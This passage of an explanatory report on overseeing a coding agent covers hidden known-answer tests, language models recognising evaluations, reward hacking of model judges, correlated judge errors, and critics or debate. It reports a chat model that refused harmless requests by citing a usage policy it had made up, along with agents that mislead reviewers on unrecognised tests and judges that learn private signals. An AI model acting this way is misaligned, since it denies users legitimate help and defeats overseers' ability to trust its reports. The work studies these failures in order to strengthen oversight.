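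*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version of this model that also accounts for how sharply each question separates strong language models from weak ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) puts new questions on an existing scale by using anchor items, whose difficulty has already been measured on a panel of reference models. The scale becomes unreliable for models much stronger or weaker than the panel, so testing them requires new items near their level. Anchor items also have to stay in use for a while, which exposes them to the problems that rotation is meant to prevent.

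A simpler precaution for pull requests is to test the old and new versions of the agent on the same new batch, with a third group of engineers who see only the code. Any difference between the versions then can't come from a change of batch. The batch still needs to be suitably difficult, because if engineers are right 90 per cent of the time from the code alone, no description can add more than ten percentage points. The share of flawed changes and the kinds of bug should also stay similar from batch to batch.

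Collecting new cases from whatever the current agent gets wrong makes every batch harder by design, so scores from different batches are not comparable. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also describes a proof by the institute's researchers that progress can stall after a few rounds when a benchmark alternates between training a model and collecting cases it gets wrong.

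### When does misleading stop paying?

New cases give no protection if the explainer can tell that they are tests. Suppose the developer mixes known-answer cases into the agent's ordinary work, where the agent earns a reward whenever an engineer approves a change. A share *q* of all cases are tests, and the agent recognises a share *d* of those. It describes the recognised tests honestly and misleads everywhere else. Misleading gains *g* on an ordinary case and costs *L* on an unrecognised test, both compared with honesty. The average gain per case from this strategy is:

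(1 − *q*)*g* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L*

Misleading stops paying when this is negative, which happens when:

*q*(1 − *d*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*g*

If 5 per cent of cases are tests and the agent recognises none of them, the penalty must exceed 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times the gain. If it recognises 80 per cent of them, only 1 per cent of cases are unrecognised tests, and the penalty must exceed 95 times the gain. The table gives the minimum ratio of penalty to gain for other values.

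| Share of cases that are tests | None recognised | 50% recognised | 80% recognised | 95% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 495 | 1,980 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 95 | 380 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 45 | 180 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 20 | 80 |

Simple scoring schemes fall far short of these ratios. If a misleading description gains one point on an ordinary case and loses one on a test, more than half of all cases must be tests to deter misleading, even when the agent recognises none of them. Developers can raise the penalty, but a training algorithm learns only from penalties the agent receives. If 5 per cent of cases are tests and the agent recognises 80 per cent of them, even an agent that misleads whenever it doesn't recognise a test would be penalised in only about one case in a hundred. Training might be unstable if such rare cases carried such large penalties.

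The condition also assumes that every ordinary case is equally valuable to the agent. A penalty that deters the agent from misleading on average may not deter it on a single change that matters far more than the rest.

Evaluators benefit when the agent mistakes ordinary cases for tests. If it does this for a share *f* of ordinary cases and describes those honestly, its gain shrinks to (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*g*. With *f* at 50 per cent, the ratio of 95 falls to 47.5. Making ordinary cases look more like tests is therefore as useful as disguising the tests.

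### Gold questions and fictional bombs

Companies that pay many people online for small tasks, such as labelling images, have for years mixed in hidden tests called gold questions. The companies already know the answers, and they reject workers who get too many wrong. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed how workers could identify these questions without any clue in the wording. Gold questions are expensive to make, so companies reuse a small set for all workers, and each one appears more often than an ordinary question. If workers install a browser plug-in that sends a fingerprint of every question to a shared server, the server can count the fingerprints and flag the common ones.

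Checco and colleagues modelled a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. After 50 workers had used the plug-in, the chance of recognising a gold question was above 99.9 per cent. If one question in ten on a page is gold, this recognition rate would raise the penalty needed to deter careless work from 9 times the gain to more than 9,000 times.

They then simulated the attack on the records of two real jobs. The simulated workers answered the flagged questions as the real workers had and ignored the rest. Their average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70 per cent needed to avoid rejection. In the first job, they could finish in about a fifth of the original time if gold questions were scarce or few workers judged each ordinary question. In the second job, which had 76,183 judgements, they took about half the original time.

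A live test with 244 workers was more encouraging. When the plug-in flagged every gold question, workers spent longer on those questions, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. However, the workers knew that the task's designers had supplied the plug-in, so they may have behaved better than they would have in private. The result shows that people who recognise a hidden test do not necessarily cheat, but an explainer rewarded for approvals during training has a stronger incentive to cheat than these workers did.

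The countermeasures were expensive or ineffective. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4 to 12.4 per cent would have added an estimated 54 per cent to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used gold question made no significant difference. Checco and colleagues thought it would be ideal to give every worker new, sufficiently different gold questions, so rotation can help against recognition as well as overfitting. But it would have to cover the whole set, because any case that appears unusually often can be recognised as a test.

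Airport security has the opposite problem, because the content of a test can reveal that it is a test. Real bombs are so rare in luggage that screeners would hardly ever see one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners find out immediately afterwards whether they missed it, and under European Union rules many airports give extra training to those who miss too many.

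Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images where the software had added a weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase, because clutter made odd positions less noticeable.

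Screeners at that airport caught 88 per cent of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The score is still useful for identifying weak screeners, since those who do better on fictional threats also do better in a separate certification test. Similarly, planted bugs may well show which of two descriptions helps engineers more, while overstating how many real bugs the engineers would find.

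Threat image projection at airports tests the overseer, whereas a hidden test pull request tests the overseer and the explainer together, and either may recognise it as a test. An engineer who notices a planted bug because it looks artificial will seem more perceptive than usual, and an agent that notices will seem more honest. Evaluators can reduce both errors by inspecting planted cases before using them, as some versions of threat image projection allow.

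### Do language models recognise tests?

Recent models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. A developer who monitored only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

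Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six openly available models. In every model, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity) distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's output for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention one. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model spoke of being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

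Such a probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it. To study recognition more directly, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. With no hint in its instructions, the model added the symbol when answering 91 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 8 per cent of real users' messages. If a coding agent recognised tests at those rates and 5 per cent of its cases were tests, the penalty for gaming a test would have to be about 190 times the gain from gaming to deter it.

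The model recognised tests much more often in some benchmarks than in others. It never added the symbol to requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, although the original model had mentioned a possible evaluation in 14 per cent of its HarmBench responses. So the symbol probably misses some cases of recognition. Exam-like questions seem to be the easiest to identify as tests, which is a reason to present known-answer cases as ordinary pull requests, with the usual history and comments.

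Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In one study that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly. Another found at most small effects on the answers of openly available models.

Evaluators can't yet measure *d* well enough to choose a penalty with confidence. Asking a model whether it recognised a test changes the situation, so its answer may not reflect what it recognised earlier. Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol to check three kinds of method for detecting recognition from a model's internal activity, and none worked reliably. It would be safer to assume that the agent recognises most planted cases.

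Another option is to choose the tests afterwards. The agent describes every change, and evaluators then pick 5 per cent at random for a thorough investigation. The agent cannot recognise the tests because nobody has chosen them when it writes its descriptions. Such audits are slow, and they miss some flaws. If an audit catches only half of the misleading descriptions, the penalty has to be roughly twice as large, just as it would if the agent recognised half the tests. But audits use real changes, whereas planted cases may not represent the decisions that engineers face.

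### Tricks that work on every case

All these methods protect the test cases, but an explainer can also exploit a weakness in whoever judges them. Suppose a judge model tends to approve any change whose description mentions a long list of passing tests. An agent that learns this can use it on pull requests it has never seen, so its approval rate will rise on hidden cases as well as familiar ones. A developer who looks only at approvals will mistake the trick for a skill that generalises.

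Test cases with known answers can expose this trick, because the judge will approve more flawed changes. Held-out problems exposed reward hacking this way in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, but they did not stop the model from exploiting the judge. Later experiments with a critic measured the same kind of exploitation on validation questions.

Other tricks can raise decision accuracy itself. If an agent and a judge train together, they may develop a code, such as an opening word that signals the answer. The judge would then decide correctly even on hidden or rotating cases, although an engineer would learn nothing from the same descriptions. To detect this, evaluators have to test the descriptions on someone the agent was not trained to convince.

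## Does changing the evaluator stop the gaming?

If a coding agent has learned to signal the right verdict with its opening word, an engineer who has never worked with it will not notice the signal. Such a fresh evaluator should therefore expose any trick that relies on one evaluator's habits, but tricks that exploit a weakness most evaluators share will still work.

Suppose misleading descriptions fool each of three evaluators 30 per cent of the time. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, a description fools all three only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 per cent of the time. But suppose 10 per cent of the misleading descriptions contain a trick that works on every evaluator, and each of the others has about a 22 per cent chance of fooling any given evaluator. Each evaluator is still fooled 30 per cent of the time, but 11 per cent of the descriptions now fool all three. Adding evaluators can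 bring that figure closer to 10 per cent, but not below it.

| Evaluators who must all approve | Misleading descriptions that pass if mistakes are independent | Misleading descriptions that pass if 10% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

### A trick that spread to other judges

Liu and colleagues treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They had this gold-standard judge score answers to everyday requests from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out reasoning that imitated the gold judge's. The researchers then trained three chat models to get high scores from the small judges. The gold judge also scored the chat models, but its scores did not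 affect their training.

When the training judge did not reason, most of the chat models eventually got its maximum score of 9 while their scores from the gold judge collapsed, which showed that they were gaming the training judge. Using a larger judge that did not reason only delayed the collapse. When the training judge was a reasoning model with four or eight billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

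Reasoning judges did not stop the gaming, although they appeared to from the scores alone. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these chat models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. The model refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, by citing a usage policy it had made up. It then added text to make its answer look finished and praised its own refusal. The trick still worked on the gold judge after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it.

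The gaming also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. GPT-4.1 is a standard judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama model beat the baseline 89.6 per cent of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent. The Llama model scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8 per cent in creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts. Chat models trained from the other two starting points scored lower.

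Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning. Chat models trained with these judges fooled them but not the gold judge. Yet the four-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as closely as its counterpart that had seen the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). A judge that learns to reason like another probably inherits some of its weaknesses, and we can't tell which ones from how closely the two agree on ordinary answers.

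These outputs answered requests rather than explained other work. A coding agent's equivalent might be a description that quotes an invented project rule or ends with a fake note of approval. An engineer would probably notice either more easily than a model would.

Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each chat model and another 32 to run the judge for about 120 hours, so judging alone took about 3,840 processor-hours. On the same hardware, training with a judge that compared pairs took roughly six times as long.

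### How independent are model judges?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make mistakes on the same cases. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much independent information as this many judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten judges built from five open models, errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right about 92 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

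The errors of leading models and small open ones were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this independence didn't make up for the open judges' lower skill. On the same benchmark, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies.

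In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases; if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's effective number of independent votes was 2.2, and at this level of correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

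A judge may also share errors with the explainer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider, so a fresh judge should preferably come from a provider other than the explainer's.

Disagreement between judges can reveal mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all share. If every judge gives a description two points too many, the scores look exactly as they would if the description were two points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as known answers, or further assumptions about the errors.

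They also calculate how much a panel helps when a developer picks the highest-scoring of *K* explanations. If very large errors are rare, and leaving aside any fixed bias, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most √(2 ln *K*) times the panel's typical error. For 1,000 explanations, that is 3.7 times. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.21, averaging over an unlimited number of judges would reduce the typical error to √0.21, or 46 per cent, of a single judge's. The limit would then fall from 3.7 to 1.7 times a single judge's typical error.

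### Training against a panel

These correlations come from ordinary answers. Training can make the problem worse, because it rewards any errors the judges can be made to share. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. The model judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Judges not used in the training then assessed the same answers.

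| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |
| The same three, if their mistakes were independent | 24% | 47% |

The last row multiplies the three judges' individual rates, which gives the share of wrong answers that would pass all three if their errors were independent. Before training, shared weaknesses nearly doubled that share. Training then raised each judge's own error rate, so even independent judges would have passed almost half of the wrong answers.

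Rewarding the model only when all three judges approved did not help. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56 to 85 per cent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, the gap between approval and accuracy was about 9 points, compared with 74 when it could not.

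Earlier work found similar limits. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not prevent some real cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward was the average score from four evaluators, including the model itself. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising.

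Giving evaluators some known answers worked much better. When the researchers included the correct answer in 10 per cent of the evaluators' prompts, accuracy remained stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. The 1 per cent result seems surprising, because tests that rare need a 99-fold penalty to deter the model from misleading evaluators. One likely reason is that this model could already solve over 90 per cent of the problems honestly, so it had little to gain from fooling the evaluators. A weaker explainer might need many more known-answer cases.

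Another remedy Zhou found was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it had to assess. Telling the judge to recalculate still left it accepting 72 per cent of wrong answers, but making it commit to an answer first cut the figure to 1.2 per cent. A judge that works independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should be at most about 7 per cent.

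The remedy depends on the judge being able to do the task. On programming problems, it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. The judge also checks only whether the final answer matches, so training with it would reward correct answers but not clear explanations. An engineer could still borrow the idea by writing down what a change should do before reading the agent's description, although nobody seems to have tested this.

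### Rotating and replacing judges

Developers can also switch between judges during training. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents that use tools, can choose the judge's instructions at random for each call. This should stop tricks that depend on one fixed wording, but the judge model stays the same. Liu and colleagues' trick still worked after several changes to the gold judge's instructions.

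Rotating the models themselves may do more, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) suggests how much. Some judges accept meaningless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues predicted which of these a model would exploit first by calculating each one's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share containing the trick × share of those the judge accepts

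Exploitation emerged in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. Exploitation began sooner when exposure was higher, roughly in proportion.

Suppose a trick appears in 2 per cent of the 256 answers at each step and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time. The trick earns about three rewards per step. If developers rotate three judges and the other two always reject the trick, it earns about one reward per step on average. By the same relationship, exploitation would start about three times later, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this with rotating judges. Rotation would not delay exploitation of a trick that all three judges accept at the same rate, because the trick would be rewarded as often as before.

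When one trick is blocked, the model may find another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues programmed the reward to reject a particular trick, and each time the model exploited a different one. The model almost never produced these tricks naturally, so the researchers had planted them in its earlier training data. The experiment therefore does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

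Replacing the judge after each round of training has limits too. In simulations from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model every round reduced reward hacking but never eliminated it, and the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

The choice of replacement evaluator matters a great deal, and size is a poor guide for choosing one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained the same small model separately against three judges with seven or eight billion parameters. At the start, each judge was set to accept 80 per cent of correct answers and accepted between 16 and 28 per cent of wrong ones. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers, the Llama judge 76 per cent and the OLMo judge 89 per cent.

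Even a judge that no explainer has gamed can become outdated. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones as well. On hard mathematics problems, all nine combinations of judge and training method did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the newer answers. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, with little loss of accuracy on the older ones.

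Nearly all the judges also did worse, by up to 10 points, on questions they had not seen in training. This complicates rotating the test cases, because a judge's accuracy may fall on new cases even if the explanations are just as good. Evaluators can retrain a judge on the explainer's latest output without making the judge less fresh, as long as its verdicts don't influence the explainer's training or selection.

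### Bringing in new people

People's mistakes seem more independent of each other than models' mistakes. By Kohli's measure, the effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most annotators made would have counted as correct.

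Even so, a model trained on an automatic reward can learn tricks that also fool people who had no part in the training. This happened to the students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues. Such training can also make a model's writing clearer to people who weren't involved in it, as it did for OpenAI's contractors.

An engineer from another team isn't used to the agent's style, but also knows less about the payment system and how often the agent's descriptions are wrong. Comparing such engineers directly with the regular reviewers would mix up these effects. Evaluators can separate them by testing both groups on descriptions from before and after the agent's training. The table gives invented false acceptance rates.

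| Reviewers | Agent before training | Agent after training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reviewers | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Newcomers | 35% | 38% | 3 points |

After training, the agent fools the regular reviewers twice as often as before, but its success rate with the newcomers has barely changed. This suggests that it has learned something specific to the regular reviewers. The newcomers are useful for detecting this even though they started out as worse reviewers and the two groups are now almost equally easy to fool.

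Practice on cases with known answers, with feedback after each one, might teach newcomers some of the skill they lack and how much to trust the agent. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimate by Berger and colleagues was very uncertain and no experiment appears to have tested whether feedback helps newcomers resist an explainer trained to mislead.

Feedback could also spoil the test. If the agent signals its answers with an opening word, newcomers who practise on its current descriptions will learn the signal, and the test depends on their not knowing it. It would be safer to let them practise on descriptions written before the training began, or by another agent.

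The supply of newcomers is also limited. The 208-hour check worked out earlier would occupy six people for about a week each. If developers use the result to choose between versions of the agent, they have fitted their choice to those six people and need different ones for the next check.

### Alarm or defence?

A fresh evaluator can warn developers of gaming if they keep it out of training and selection and compare its verdicts with the training judge's. The comparison is most informative on cases where the correct answer is known.

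| Training judge | Fresh evaluator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts more flawed work | No change | A trick fitted to the training judge |
| Accepts more flawed work | Accepts more flawed work | A shared weakness |
| Decides more accurately | No change | A private signal, or an explanation the fresh evaluator lacks the skill to use |
| Decides more accurately | Decides more accurately | A better explanation, or leakage that any reader can follow |

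Without known answers, developers can see only whether the two evaluators' verdicts diverge. Divergence is a good reason to stop training and investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that no gaming is happening. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge detected the problem with the judges that did not reason but missed the trick learned from the reasoning judges.

A fresh evaluator works as a defence when a decision also needs its approval to take effect, for example when a second engineer must approve every change to the payment code. This blocks tricks that fool only the first evaluator, but it adds another review and probably leads to more rejections of sound work. The protection weakens once the second engineer's verdicts are used to train the agent, because the agent can then learn to convince both reviewers.

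Neither use helps much when all the available evaluators share a weakness. Developers then have to give the evaluator better information. Kenton and colleagues, for example, kept the same frozen judge but added a critic and word limits.

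## When does a critic help the overseer decide correctly?

A second AI system, the critic, can tell the overseer what the explainer left out. In the payment example, the critic would read the coding agent's description and the changed code, and might warn the engineer that one line drops the currency from a refund. She could check that line in a minute, but might have needed an hour to find it herself.

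Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this idea, AI safety via debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable human judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent, while an opponent only has to find one part that fails. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

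That hope concerns debaters that have already learned to win through training. The experiments below involve no training on the judge's verdicts and test only whether a judge decides better after hearing from a critic.

The usual comparison is consultancy, where the judge hears from one consultant and no critic. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time.

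### Hidden texts and assigned sides

In the first tests, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, but neither one nor two turns of argument made human judges significantly more accurate. When Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge in 2023, skilled human debaters helped more than a consultant did, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

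Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debate work with language models. Their debaters could read the story but the judges could not, and a tool marked which quotations came from the text. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds with a limit of 900 words, so judges in a debate did not have more to read. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time from the question alone, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate. For model judges the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent.

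When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The debate result fits the premise of Irving and his co-authors, since skill helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than the wrong one. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

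Hiding the text makes a critic look more useful than it would be to most overseers. A judge who can't see the story knows almost nothing about it, so any genuine quotation helps, and in a debate one side always has a reason to supply a quotation the other left out. In consultancy, human judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The engineer can open the code whenever she likes, so a critic has to help her understand evidence she already has, which is harder.

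Assigning the consultant a side also widens the gap between debate and consultancy. Suppose a judge believes a consultant 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is (90 + 40) ÷ 2 = 65 per cent. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80 per cent of the time, the same judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 per cent. A debate that gives 75 per cent accuracy is therefore ten points better than the first consultancy and five points worse than the second.

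Assigning the explainer a side tests how a judge copes with an explainer that misleads half the time. Letting the explainer choose its side is closer to how people use current models, but a judge who believes everything then scores better than they should, as in the imaginary OpenTrust protocol.

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested both versions on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in the mathematics, coding and logic tasks, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When only the debaters had the article, debate beat a judge answering alone without it, but not a judge who had read it.

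When the consultant chose which answer to defend, the judge believed it just as readily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding a critic to argue for the other answer made the judge much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. So the critic's advantage was not entirely due to a weak baseline, although the judge in these tests had to choose between two answers rather than review a piece of work.

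### When the judge can see the work

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to the engineer's situation. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal had a strong model solve a problem and a weaker judge decide whether the solution was correct. The judge always saw both the problem and the solution. In one condition, called consultancy, the strong model defended its own solution in two speeches. In the other, a second copy of the model acted as critic. The critic first said whether it agreed with the solution. Then both copies made speeches, and neither had to defend a position it had not chosen.

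The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The table shows the five pairings. Its false acceptance rates are approximate, because they are calculated from published shares of all verdicts, and some runs covered slightly different problems or solutions.

| Explainer and critic → judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with critic (points) | False acceptance rate, consultancy → with critic | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, consultancy → with critic |
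|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from instructing the judge to be very suspicious of the explainer. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from adding a critic fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider that figure more reliable, so they give the overall range as 7 to 16 points.

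Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. As a share of all verdicts, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and false rejections did not rise. The critic also helped when it agreed with a solution. When Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it tended to reject correct ones that it could not have found itself. After reading the critic's opening statement, it accepted correct solutions 33 points more often.

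The extra text alone does not explain the gains. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse. The judge also did not need a long debate. In the three successful pairings, its verdict after reading only the critic's opening statement matched its verdict after reading the whole exchange 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

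In June 2026 the team added mathematics problems for the two Qwen pairs and the gpt-oss pair. The critic improved on consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, bringing the total to five successes in eight. For gpt-oss, however, the critic only restored the accuracy lost after the explainer's defence. The judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 after the explainer had defended it, and 0.75 again with a critic.

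### A better critic, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help, one of which is that it must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They measured this by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge who saw only the solution. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, its score was less than one point higher than the judge's or slightly lower. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious test did not predict which pairings would benefit.

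The judge also has to check the critic's claim, rather than just decide how much to trust it. One programming task asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. Without a critic, the judge accepted a wrong solution. The critic then pointed out that the sum for a tree with *n* nodes is always at least 2*n* − 1, while the program only ruled out sums below *n*. The judge worked through a three-node example that neither side had tried, saw the program fail, and rejected it.

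On another task, by contrast, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and it approved the program with 99 per cent confidence.

This explanation is only a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which of them matters. The figures for how often judges checked the work come from Claude Opus's labels of the transcripts, and nobody compared those labels with a person's.

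The evidence for the first condition is stronger. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with one as large as the critic, the gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler instructions, it shrank to 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The judge's macro-F1 with a critic stayed at about 0.84, so the gain shrank because the larger judge did almost as well without a critic, not because it used criticism less well.

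The second condition is harder to assess. In the successful pairings, the judge with a critic scored within three points of the critic, so the critic's verdict would have been almost as good a label. A judge adds something only if it can overrule a critic that is wrong. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the problems the critic gets wrong are harder for everyone, but the judge still seems to have often adopted the critic's view. An engineer who does the same is letting a second AI system make the decision in place of the first. Judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots.

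Another debate researcher objected that a critic free to agree is not an adversary, so the experiment tested an elaborate grading procedure rather than debate. The team accepted that its format is cooperative. It had let the critic choose its position so that the comparison with a consultant, which also chooses, would be fair. It hopes to test both cooperative and fully competitive versions in training. The results therefore support asking for an honest second opinion, but they provide much less evidence about a critic that must attack every solution, including correct ones.

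The same researcher pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, so a judge guessing at random could appear to improve under debate. This objection mattered less because balanced accuracy, which does not have this bias, rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings.

### Invented faults

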